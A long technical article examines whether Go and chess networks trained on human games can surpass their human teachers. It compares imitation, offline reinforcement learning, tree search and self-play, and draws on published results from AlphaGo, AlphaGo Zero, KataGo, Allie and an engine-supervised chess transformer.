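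Such a match would also need clean training data. In the unfiltered games that Carlson collected from players rated above 3,000, between 76% and 98% came from accounts that were openly run by engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A network trained on them could learn to associate very high ratings with engine-like play. If it then beat every human, its wins would be little evidence of what a network can learn from people.

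Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie's strength directly by having it play people on Lichess. One version always asked the network for a 2,500-rated player's moves and chose the most probable one. Against opponents rated around 2,500, it performed at 2,260, which corresponds to about 20% of the points. A version that set the rating to match its opponent and sampled its moves did worse, performing at 2,136. Even the stronger version fell 240 points short of a level that many players in its data had reached. A request for 3,000 would have to make up the same shortfall before it could gain anything.

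In Go, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, set KataGo's human model to three ranks and had it play 200 games without search against a program of each rank:

| Rank requested | Wins with the most probable move | Wins when sampling moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

The model played below the requested rank when it sampled its moves. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that one badly chosen move can lose a game. It played well above the requested rank when it always chose its most probable move, as one would expect if this works like a majority vote among players of that rank. The 2-dan setting's 96% score is a lead of about 550 Elo points, which would put it between 4 and 5 dan if the opposing program really played at 2 dan. That is about as strong as earlier networks trained on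 human games had been without search. The experiment doesn't show whether the 9-dan setting would gain similarly, and the model's only settings above 9 dan are the professional ones.

KataGo's professional settings go by year instead of strength. If a user asked a version trained only on human games for a year later than any in its data, it would be more likely to produce new fashions than stronger moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves hardly changed from 1950 until the mid-2010s, so the network would have almost no improvement to extend.

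### Could a model infer how a wiser player would move?

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the most ambitious argument for such requests on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2023. He disputed the claim that a system trained to predict people can only copy them. If the network is good enough, he argued, one could ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the network might predict their behavior from what it has learned about real people. In his view, predicting text very well requires some understanding of the people and events that produced it.

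For this to work in Go, the differences between weak and strong players would have to point towards even stronger play. Here are two invented examples, in which the last row continues each trend by the same ratio of odds:

| Players' rating | Choose a capture that takes some reading | Invade a corner early at the 3-3 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 8% |
| 2,400 | 40% | 4% |
| 2,800 | 64% | 2% |
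| 3,200 (no such player) | 83% | 1% |

Continuing the first trend leads to better play if stronger players choose the capture because it works. Continuing the second would lead a model to avoid a good move, the early 3-3 invasion. Teachers discouraged it before AlphaGo, so experienced players would have avoided it more than beginners did, and a model that continued the trend would play it even less than the experienced players.

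Sutskever would presumably reply that a good enough predictor does more than continue trends. It could learn that strong players choose moves because those moves win, identify positions that professionals overrate, and correct for the error. This may be possible, but identifying professionals' errors wouldn't lower the network's loss, so the correction would have to arise as a by-product.

During training, ELF OpenGo kept getting stronger long after its agreement with professional moves had levelled off. This suggests that going from professional to superhuman play requires different changes from those that turn an amateur into a professional. A model that extends the trend in human games may therefore not reach superhuman play.

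The network would also need to find the moves the wiser player would make. It could know that such a player would read a fight 40 moves deep without knowing what the reading would show. Allie's shortfall at 2,500 shows that this can be a problem even when the player does exist. Sutskever's argument is stronger when a network can write out its reasoning before it answers, because it can then do more computation than in a single pass.

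### Learning from who won

Game records also include the result, which a program that only copies moves doesn't use. A program can use the results to estimate which moves tend to win and choose those, even if most people preferred something else. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning because the program learns from rewards (here, wins and losses) in a fixed set of records, without playing any games during training.

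In the earlier example, 70% of strong players chose move A, although B won more often (55% against 45%). A program that learns from results can discover that B is better. It can therefore avoid some of the errors most players make, as long as at least a few players avoided them.

The simplest version trains a network only on the winners' moves, or gives those moves more weight. This is crude, because winners also blunder and losers play many good moves. A more thorough method estimates Q(s, a), the chance of winning after move a in position s. In Go, where the players alternate, the estimates should satisfy

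Q(s, a) = 1 − max Q(s′, b)

where s′ is the position after the move and b is any reply the opponent could make. If the move ends the game, Q is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the estimates until both sides of the equation roughly agree.

The equation lets the program combine parts of different games. Suppose Black plays an excellent invasion, makes a mistake ten moves later and loses. That result makes the invasion look bad. But if other games contain the correct continuation from a similar position, the equation passes the higher estimate there back to the invasion. The program can then play the start of one game and the finish of another, even if that combination never occurred in the records.

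Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared this approach with plain copying. They proved that, under certain conditions, learning from sufficiently noisy records of mediocre play can outperform copying an expert, especially in long tasks. In experiments on robot manipulation, maze navigation and Atari video games, modern offline methods did significantly better than copying when rewards were sparse or the data came from noisy sources. Go fits that description well, since the only reward comes at the end of a long game full of mistakes. But none of those tasks is a board game against a skilled opponent, who will look for positions the program misjudges.

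The method's main difficulty is estimating the value of moves that nobody tried. Suppose five of the 250 legal moves in a position appear in the records, and the best of them wins 50% of the time. Suppose also that each of the other 245 wins 40% of the time, but the network's estimates for them are typically off by five points in either direction. If those errors are independent, the highest of the 245 estimates will be about 14 points too high, so the program will play an untried move that appears to win 54% of the time. In self-play it would soon start losing with that move and correct the estimate, but a fixed set of records can't provide the correction.

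Offline methods therefore lower their estimates for unfamiliar moves or restrict the program to moves that people plausibly play. Both precautions make it harder to find good moves that people neglected. If professionals almost never played the early 3-3 invasion, and the few who did handled the continuation badly, a program trained with either precaution would be unlikely to try it.

Results can mislead even for common moves. If B is popular mainly with stronger players, it will win more often whether or not it is the better move, so the program has to take ratings into account. It also needs about 470 games to detect the ten-point difference between A and B with reasonable confidence, and about 12,000 to detect a two-point difference. Few positions recur after the opening, so a network has to pool results from similar positions.

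### Why AlphaGo's value network memorised its games

AlphaGo's developers ran into this shortage of results when they tried to train a value network on KGS games. The collection contained 29.4 million moves to predict but only about 160,000 results. The network's mean squared error in predicting the winner was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and all carry the same result, so the network could lower its training error by memorising each game's result instead of learning to judge the position.

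Silver and colleagues solved the problem with self-play. Their tuned policy network played 30 million games against itself, and they took one position from each. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so almost no memorisation remained.

For the comparison network they later built alongside AlphaGo Zero, the small weight on results was a remedy that needed only human games. The loss was roughly

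0.01 × (z − v)² − log p(a)

where z is the result, v is the network's prediction of it, and p(a) is the probability it gave to the human's move. With so little weight on the result, the network forms its features mainly by predicting moves, which differ from position to position, and has little to gain from memorising who won. Its error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 on new KGS games. Calling every position even would score 0.25 on that scale, so it had learned something real, though a single position often leaves the winner in doubt. (The earlier errors may use a different scale, so the gaps between training and test are easier to compare than the errors themselves.)

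On professional games, the human-trained network's error rose to 0.207. Silver and colleagues write in one place that this network predicted the results of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero did, but their table shows the reverse. After three days of training without any human games, AlphaGo Zero had an error of 0.177. The human-trained network may have done worse partly because it had learned from amateurs' games.

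More human games should help a lot here. When Silver and colleagues trained networks on two million self-play games, they gave moves and results equal weight because they had more data. With 30 million human games, they could have used one position from each, as they did with self-play. Training repeatedly on a smaller collection is no substitute, since Allie's predictions of the winner began to overfit when Zhang, Jacob and colleagues halved its data, even though about 45 million games remained.

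Even with ample data, a value network would estimate who wins when people play on from a position, which can differ from who would win with best play. In one chess position, the engine Stockfish gave Black a 77% chance of winning, while Allie gave White 79%. Black's advantage depended on a series of precise moves, and in the game Black made a mistake and lost within five moves. In another position, Allie favoured Black and missed a winning queen sacrifice that the human player found.

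Nesov's prediction is most plausible if the light tuning includes learning from results. Training on a very large collection of games could then correct errors that most players made but some avoided. That might be enough to pass the best human of 2013, particularly if the value network also guided a search. Without learning from results or search, Allie's record in chess makes it doubtful that more games would produce a superhuman player. A model tuned only on old results can't reliably judge lines of play that people never explored, and some of AlphaZero's advantage probably comes from such lines.

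## Can search lift a human-trained network above its teachers?

Search has lifted human-trained Go networks from well below the players they copied to roughly those players' level. In the best-documented case, the program probably became stronger than the average player it learned from. Nobody has shown that a program trained without self-play can use search to beat top professionals, but the experiments that come closest did not include games against them.

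### How the search picks a move

Monte Carlo tree search stores the continuations it has tried as a tree, which grows in rounds of four steps: select, expand, evaluate and back up.

To select, the program walks down the tree. In each position s, it follows the move a with the highest Q + U. Silver and colleagues define the second term for AlphaGo Zero as

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √n / (1 + N(s, a))

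Q(s, a) is the average result of the rounds that have gone through the move, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy network gives the move. N(s, a) is the number of rounds that have tried this move, n is the number that have tried any move in the position, and c is a constant that the programmers tune. U is therefore larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the program explores them, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

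The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, along with the policy network's probabilities for the next moves. To evaluate it, the program can use a value network, finish the game with quick, simple moves and see who wins (a playout), or average the two results. It then passes the evaluation back along the path, counting a good result for one player as a bad one for the other.

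Suppose the policy network gives a tempting capture, A, a probability of 80% and a quieter move, B, 20%. Let c be 1, and let untried moves start with a Q of 0.5. After A, the value network puts the program's chance of winning at 0.60, but the opponent has a strong reply, and with that reply on the board the estimate drops to 0.10. After B the estimate is always 0.55. The first round tries A, and the search continues like this:

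| Round | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move explored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | A | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 + 0.38 = 0.98 | 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78 | A | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.43 + 0.35 = 0.78 | 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 | B | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.43 + 0.40 = 0.83 | 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75 | A | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.30 + 0.38 = 0.68 | 0.55 + 0.14 = 0.69 | B | 0.55 |

The search finds the strong reply in round 3. It picks the opponent's moves by the same rule, applied from the opponent's side, so later rounds through A keep returning to that reply. After 20 rounds the program has tried A 8 times and B 12 times, and after 100 rounds about 18 and 82 times. It plays B, the move it has explored most, while the policy network alone would have played A.

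### What search adds to the human records

The new information comes from the rules of Go, which specify which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and who has won a finished game. A game record shows just one continuation from each position, but a program with the rules can try thousands of others. It can find that a capture fails even if the refutation never appears in the records.

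Search also weakens the pull of human habit. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, explain that the share of rounds π(a) that each move receives comes close to maximising

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log [P(a) / π(a)]

The first sum rewards moves with good results. The second penalises the search for straying from the human-trained policy, using the same kind of divergence as the training loss. The weight λ is roughly c/√n, so it falls from 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000.

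But this formula does not weaken the influence of the value network, which supplies the results that go into Q. If the network learned from human games, its evaluations will reflect beliefs that the players shared. Search can correct a wrong belief when the consequences appear within the moves it examines, as in a local fight. It is much less likely to correct a wrong belief about the opening that loses a few points a hundred moves later.

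The early 3-3 invasion, which professionals avoided before AlphaGo, shows the difficulty. Suppose a human-trained policy gives it a probability of 0.1%, while the best-looking alternative wins 55% of the time. With the example's settings, the search first tries the invasion only after about 2,500 rounds. It then keeps exploring the move only if the value network rates the resulting position highly, and people hardly ever reached that position.

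Search can even make play worse. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that search usually improves play but isn't guaranteed to. If a program has a good policy but misjudges late positions, the errors travel back up the search tree and lead it away from moves the policy had right. Too few rounds of search can also mislead it by chance.

### AlphaGo without the self-play

In 2016, Silver and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaGo to measure how much each contributed. Every version had five seconds per move on one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs.

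| Version | Self-play in training? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | No | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts, simple patterns instead of the policy network | No | 1,457 |
| Search with policy network and playouts | No | 2,416 |
| Search with policy network and value network | Yes | 2,177 |
| Search with all three | Yes | 2,890 |

Everything in the third version came from human games or from programmers. Its playouts used a second, much cruder predictor, trained on 8 million positions from human games on the Tygem server. This predictor matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took two millionths of a second per move, about 1,500 times less than the policy network. A single playout is weak evidence of who is ahead, but every playout ends in a position that the rules can score, so an average over thousands is more useful.

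The policy network and the search each rated around 1,500 on its own. Together they reached 2,416 and won 96% of their games against the policy network alone. The network often proposed the right move but needed the search to check it, and without a good network the search spent most of its time on bad moves.

The policy network learned from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS. At the paper's figure of 230 points per amateur dan, this version's rating of 2,416 puts it at about 8 dan when measured from Crazy Stone (6 dan, rated 1,929) and about 7 dan when measured from Pachi (2 dan, rated 1,298). Handicap games suggest a higher rank. This version still won 53% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four stones, which were worth three free moves under the test's rules. That would put the program at around 9 dan.

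These estimates are rough because they rely on the same uncertain program ranks that placed the policy network alone between 2 and 4 dan, but they all fall within the teachers' range. Search probably made the program stronger than its average teacher, though there is no sign that it became stronger than the best ones. Fan Hui, rated 2,908, would have been expected to win about 94% of games against it.

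Some of this strength came from programmers' knowledge of Go. The policy network received 48 layers of information about the board, including how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder would work. Silver and colleagues retrained the network on simpler inputs and tested each version in the full program. With a network given only the positions of the stones, the program won 15% of its games against the normal version, a deficit of about 300 points. Adding the order of recent moves and each group's liberties (the empty points next to it) raised that to 40%, so the remaining inputs, including those for captures and ladders, added only about 70 points.

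Playouts combined with the value network, which learned from self-play, scored 474 points higher than playouts without it. Using the value network in place of playouts was no improvement. The version with playouts and no value network won 61% of its games against the version with a value network and no playouts.

AlphaGo also played better when its search used the policy network trained on human games than when it used the version tuned by self-play, even though the tuned network was stronger without search. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, while tuning concentrates on a single best move. Because search can reject bad candidates, it gains more from the varied set.

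### The same search with two different networks

The 2016 tests compared an early network design with a program that had extra parts. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in the AlphaGo Zero paper, giving the same kind of search to AlphaGo Zero's network and to the network trained on KGS games.

Each network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their input to their output. It produced both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. Neither network used playouts or handcrafted features. Their input was the stones in the current position and the seven before it, and whose turn it was. The search ran 1,600 rounds per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

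The human-trained network matched 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. The human-trained network was also the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

The paper plots the human-trained player's rating without printing the number, but AlphaGo Zero's progress gives an upper limit. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly and took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, which was rated 3,739. The human-trained player was weaker than AlphaGo Zero was at 24 hours, so its rating was below 3,739. The best professionals of 2013 and early 2014 were rated about 3,600, so this limit doesn't rule out that the player was slightly better than any human. Even a rating of 3,739 would be about 1,450 points below the final AlphaGo Zero.

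Its new design probably made it much stronger than the version of AlphaGo rated 2,416. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same self-play games, residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. If the new design had given even half of that improvement with human games, a program rated 2,416 would have risen to about 3,000, which is professional strength and above most or all of the KGS players. This is a guess, because a better design may help less when the training games are weaker.

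The comparison also doesn't separate the number of training games from their quality. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 1.6 million in the first 24 hours if the pace was steady. The KGS collection used for the first AlphaGo had 160,000 games. The self-taught player therefore had better games and about ten times as many of them. Nesov could reasonably object that a human-trained player with 1.6 million games might have held its lead for longer.

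### Professional games up to 2014

Jacob and colleagues came close to running the experiment Gietelink Oldenziel described, though they wanted to build programs that play like people. They trained a 20-block network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014. It learned to estimate the winner from the same games, so its training used no self-play. They then added a very small search of 50 rounds per move. For each setting of c, the network with search played 1,000 games against the same network without it.

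| c | Wins against the network without search | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 57.8% |
| 10 | 63% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 74% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 85% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 57.1% |

The win rates are for a temperature of 0.3, which made both sides favour their best moves. A low c lets the search results outweigh the network's first preference sooner. With c at 0.5, only 50 rounds of search add about 600 Elo points.

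A little search made the network both stronger and better at predicting professionals' moves, as one would expect if search supplied some of the reading that a single pass misses. But when c fell from 2 to 0.5, the program kept getting stronger while its agreement with professionals dropped below that of the network without search. Some of its improvement therefore came from moves that professionals would not have chosen.

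The 600 points may overstate the improvement against other opponents. Both sides used the same network, and a search can become very good at exploiting that network's particular weaknesses. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the program against people, so they could only conclude that search should bring it closer to the level of the professionals it imitated.

### Results against people

The best evidence from play against people comes from darkfmcts3, which Tian and Zhu built by adding search to their network darkfores2. Search raised the network from 3 dan to a stable 5 dan on KGS, using 75,000 playouts per move, which took about 13 seconds on 44 GPUs. With a four-stone handicap, it won one game and lost one against a Korean 6-dan professional. A larger version came third in the January 2016 KGS computer tournament after a time-management bug made it lose a won game against Zen.

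One program trained without self-play was still several stones weaker than the professionals it had copied, even with search. It had no value network and judged positions by playouts with hand-written patterns. To save time, it searched only the network's top three to five moves in each position. Sometimes these did not include the one move that would save or kill a group, so the program could not find it however long it searched.

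Search helped Tian and Zhu's weaker networks more than their strongest, darkfores2. With 5,000 playouts per move, their first network won 96.8% of games against the same network without search, a lead of about 590 Elo points. In the same comparison, darkfores2 won 82.3%, a lead of about 270 points. A better network makes fewer of the mistakes that crude playouts can expose.

The deep-learning version of Zen did better against professionals, winning one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, in November 2016. But by then DeepMind had published its method of training a value network through self-play, and other developers were free to use it. This win and the results of Crazy Stone's deep-learning version can count as evidence about human games alone only if the programs were trained without self-play. KataGo's human model has the same problem when it searches in its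 usual set-up, because the search uses KataGo's self-taught network.

### How far would more search go?

Silver and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as the number of rounds grows. With unlimited computing power, it would surpass humans even with an untrained network, and we couldn't learn anything about human games from a superhuman result. So the search has to be limited to what a real machine can do.

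Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's rating grew as it was given more hardware, at two seconds a move. The number of parallel search threads increases in the first four rows below, and mainly the number of GPUs increases in the last two.

| Search threads | GPUs | Rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2,203 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 2,564 | 180 |
| 16 | 8 | 2,778 | 107 |
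| 40 | 8 | 2,890 | 85 |
| 40 | 176 | 3,140 | 56 |
| 64 | 280 | 3,168 | 42 |

Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points. The same gain would take the version without self-play from 2,416 to about 2,700, still 900 points below the best professionals of 2013. The table describes the full program, which includes a value network trained on self-play, so the human-only version may gain a somewhat different amount. Some of the slowdown in gains probably also comes from the overhead of coordinating many machines.

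Gains from search don't always shrink this fast. The final version of ELF OpenGo, by Tian and colleagues, still gained about 200 points from doubling its search. Searching for five seconds a move added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero, while search and playouts added 899 to AlphaGo's human-trained policy. Both self-taught programs had value networks trained on much stronger games, which would make each extra round of search more informative.

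A modern human-only network would probably gain something between AlphaGo's 50 points per doubling and ELF OpenGo's 200. Older networks trained on professional games reached 4 or 5 dan on KGS without search, or about 1,700 on AlphaGo's scale. If Jacob and colleagues' network started there, and its 600-point gain held up against other opponents, it would rate about 2,300 with 50 rounds. More search would then have these effects:

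| Gain per doubling | Rating with 1,600 rounds | Rating with 25,600 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,550 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 200 | 3,300 | 4,100 |

The larger search is about the size of KataGo's in Seoul, where it reportedly examined 26,000 variations per move. Only the last row exceeds the best professionals' rating of about 3,600. That estimate assumes that a value network trained on human games makes search as productive as it was for ELF OpenGo, and that the gain per doubling stays constant over nine doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the program would be as strong as a strong professional but would need about four more doublings, to about 400,000 rounds per move, to match the best humans of 2013. Nobody seems to have measured the gain for a modern network trained only on human games, though doing so would require little more than running Jacob and colleagues' program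 with longer searches.

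## What does self-play supply that human games do not?

Self-play supplies training targets that get better as the network improves, whereas human game records stay the same. The program also plays out the positions that its own evaluations lead it into, so the result of each game can correct those evaluations.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

Silver and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero with random parameters, so its first games were close to random play. In each round of training, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations before every move. For each position, the program stored π, the share of the search each legal move received, and z, which was 1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost.

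The training process drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusted the network's move probabilities p and its prediction of the winner v to lower the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second is the same cross-entropy that trains a network on human moves, with the search's shares as the target instead of the human's move. The third is a small penalty on large parameters, which discourages memorising. In it, θ stands for all the network's parameters and c is 0.0001.

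After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in fifty.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
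| Training steps, of 2,048 positions each | 700,000 | 3.1 million |

The program from the shorter run beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

### Why does each round give a better target?

The earlier example of a search shows how this works. The network gave a tempting capture, A, a probability of 80%, but after 100 rounds the search had spent only 18 on it and the rest on a quieter move, B. Training on those shares moves the network's probability for A from 80% towards 18%, and the next search of the position starts from there. If the network learns each target exactly and the value estimates stay the same, the numbers develop like this:

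| Search | Network's probability of A beforehand | Share of 100 search rounds spent on A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 18% |
| Second | 18% | 5% |
| Third | 5% | 3% |

In self-play, the network trains on the results of its own searches, so it learns to suggest immediately a move that first took 100 rounds of search to find. The next search can then use its rounds to explore what happens after that move.

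Self-play also improves the value estimates. The winner z comes from games in which both sides search, so the network learns who wins when strong players continue from a position. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers games towards such positions, the program loses more of those games than the network predicted, and training lowers the estimate.

Search is not guaranteed to improve the policy. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero* (2023) explains that it does so as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a move can score better in a search with approximate values without being better in the real game. The 400 test games gave AlphaGo Zero some protection against such false improvements.

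The loop also needs a way to try moves to which the network gives a low probability. In the earlier example, the 3-3 invasion had a probability of 0.1%, and the search took about 2,500 rounds to try it, more than AlphaGo Zero ever used on a move in training. Silver and colleagues therefore replaced a quarter of the network's probability at the start of each search with random noise, most of which goes to a handful of moves. If the noise raises the invasion's probability to 5%, the search in that example tries it after about 25 rounds.

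Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found that a good move often looked bad at first, so the search stopped trying it. KataGo therefore gives each move it has tried a minimum number of rounds. For a move with a probability of 5% in a search of 600 rounds, the minimum is about eight. If the move still looks bad, KataGo subtracts the extra rounds from the training target, so that the network doesn't learn to play it.

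The amount of search per move also affects how much the network learns. Wu explains that a search with few rounds seldom departs far from the network's initial move probabilities, so the network has little to learn from it. But longer searches mean fewer games, and each game supplies only one result for training the value estimates. KataGo's main run used a long search on a quarter of the moves and a much shorter one on the rest, and trained only on the positions with the long search.

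As the network improves, it should learn less from its search. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) compared an early and a late KataGo network with the results of their searches, which ran for 100,000 rounds per move. The late, stronger network was closer to its search results on average, but its largest disagreements with them were more extreme. The sample was only a few games, but it suggests that a stronger network can still learn from search, though less often.

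AlphaGo Zero's games show what self-play can discover from the rules alone. After three hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and after 19 hours its play showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups would live or die. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was a 3-3 invasion that professionals also played, but it later played another variation more often, one that professionals had not known. It learned ladders surprisingly late.

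### Self-play from a human start

The first AlphaGo used a simpler kind of self-play to refine its human-trained policy network. Silver and colleagues had the network play 10,000 batches of 128 games against earlier versions of itself, which took one day on 50 GPUs. Neither side searched. After each batch, they changed the network's parameters ρ in proportion to

z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

added up over the moves of the games. Every move in a won game becomes more probable, and every move in a lost game less so. A blunder in a won game gets the same encouragement as the move that won it, and the program relies on many games to average out the difference. AlphaGo Zero's search instead gives a separate verdict on the moves in each position.

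Even this crude signal improved the network, which then beat its former self in more than 80% of games and beat Pachi, running 100,000 simulations a move, in 85%. The 11% score against Pachi that people often compare with this result came from the older network of Maddison and colleagues. AlphaGo's own human-trained network had won 55% of its tournament games against Pachi, but Pachi ran up to 400,000 simulations in that tournament, so the improvement from 55% to 85% may come partly from facing a weaker opponent.

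The day of self-play covered 1.28 million games, eight times as many as the network had learned from before. Self-play contributed most to the value network. AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on the refined policy's games than with one trained on the human-trained policy's games. For the match with Lee Sedol, the team trained the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, then repeated the process several times with the improved program.

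Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo Master's network on human games, then improved it with the same self-play algorithm, search and network design as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike Zero, Master kept the handcrafted inputs and playouts of AlphaGo Lee. Master won 60 straight games against top professionals.

Starting from human games therefore doesn't limit a program to a low level of play. It might limit the program slightly, since Master's rating was 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero's. But Master's handcrafted inputs, its playouts or a difference in the amount of training could also explain that gap, and Silver and colleagues don't report how long Master trained.

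Nesov predicted that a little tuning would make a human-trained model superhuman. One day of self-play without search was nowhere near enough for AlphaGo's network, while self-play with search was enough for Master. The compute needed for self-play with search has since fallen sharply. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years and ELF OpenGo's at 74 GPU-years. KataGo started from random play and passed ELF OpenGo's final strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. Tuning a good human-trained network should take no more compute than that. If Nesov's tuning may include self-play with search, he is very probably right, but the same tuning would also work on a network that had never seen a human game.

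### The same method with a better target

AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by predicting moves, but the moves were chosen by a search instead of a person. Without search, the network had a rating of 3,055, compared with 1,517 for AlphaGo's policy network trained on human games. That difference is about as large as the gap between the best humans and the full AlphaGo Zero program.

Not all of it comes from the target, because the networks differed in other ways:

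| | Human-trained network (2016) | AlphaGo Zero's network (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that choose the move | 13 | about 80 |
| Parameters, counted from the layer sizes | about 4 million | about 46 million |
| Input | 48 layers of information, including ladders | stones, recent positions and whose turn it is |
| Games | 160,000 | 29 million |
| Positions processed in training, with repeats | 5.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
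| Target for each position | one human move | shares of the search for all moves |

The two rows before the last show that the networks did a similar amount of training, but the human-trained one went over each position about 190 times, counting rotations and reflections, while AlphaGo Zero's had a far larger supply of new positions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the number of games, as Nesov would expect.

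The newer design also helped. Switching to residual blocks and combining the policy and value networks each added about 600 points to the full program's rating. Combining the networks also made move prediction slightly less accurate, so that gain probably depends mostly on search. If the gain from residual blocks holds without search too, the games and the target would account for the remaining 900 points or so.

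The 3,055 rating is uncertain because AlphaGo Zero's network never played people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated the strength of a KataGo network without search through a chain of matches leading back to ELF OpenGo's 20 wins over professionals. The estimate was about 2,738 on the professional list, the level of a weak professional. It assumes that ELF OpenGo, with a very long search, would beat the best human at least nine times in ten. Even at 2,738, a self-taught network is about 1,200 points ahead of AlphaGo's human-trained one.

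Both estimates also show that a better training target has limits. These networks learned from choices far stronger than any human's, yet without search they would lose to the top professionals. A single pass through the network captures much of what a search finds but also misses a good deal. By the 2022 estimate, KataGo's network gains 325 points with only eight rounds of search per move and becomes superhuman beyond 128 rounds.

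### A chess network with an engine as its teacher

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained on chess positions from human games, with targets from a program. They took the positions from 10 million ordinary Lichess games and ignored the players' choices. The engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

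They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It receives a position and a candidate move, and assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges for the chance of winning. To choose a move, it evaluates every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest average chance of winning, without examining any replies.

In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Allie, the transformer that learned from 91 million human games, performed at 2,260 in blitz against people. The network trained on the engine's judgements therefore played much better, with about a ninth as many games to learn from. The comparison isn't controlled, because the networks differ in design and Allie chooses its move in one pass, while the other network needs a pass for each legal move.

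The figure of 2,895 may also overstate the network's strength. Against other programs on Lichess it rated only 2,299, while its Stockfish teacher rated 2,713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network rated lower against programs because people resign lost positions that programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably, and because the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings are poorly matched. Stockfish could also help by choosing among the network's top five moves when all of them seemed more than 99% certain to win, because the network sometimes played aimlessly in won positions without finishing the game.

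Chess networks trained by self-play perform similarly without search. Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, trains its policy network to predict the moves its search chooses in self-play games. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between programs in which Leela's policy network rated 2,292 and their own network rated 2,299. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a Lichess bot using only a Leela policy network held blitz and rapid ratings above 2,600. A later Leela network, BT4, also plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

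Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets from the same teacher, using a smaller network of 9 million parameters. The ratings below are relative to the network trained to copy Stockfish's best move.

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after each legal move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
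| Chance of winning from a position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the engine's evaluations scored about 250 points higher than one trained to copy its moves, given the same number of examples. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a record of the best move leaves out how good the alternatives were. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test it. Unlike human game records, which contain only the move played, AlphaGo Zero's targets also show which other moves came close, because they give the share of the search that went to each move.

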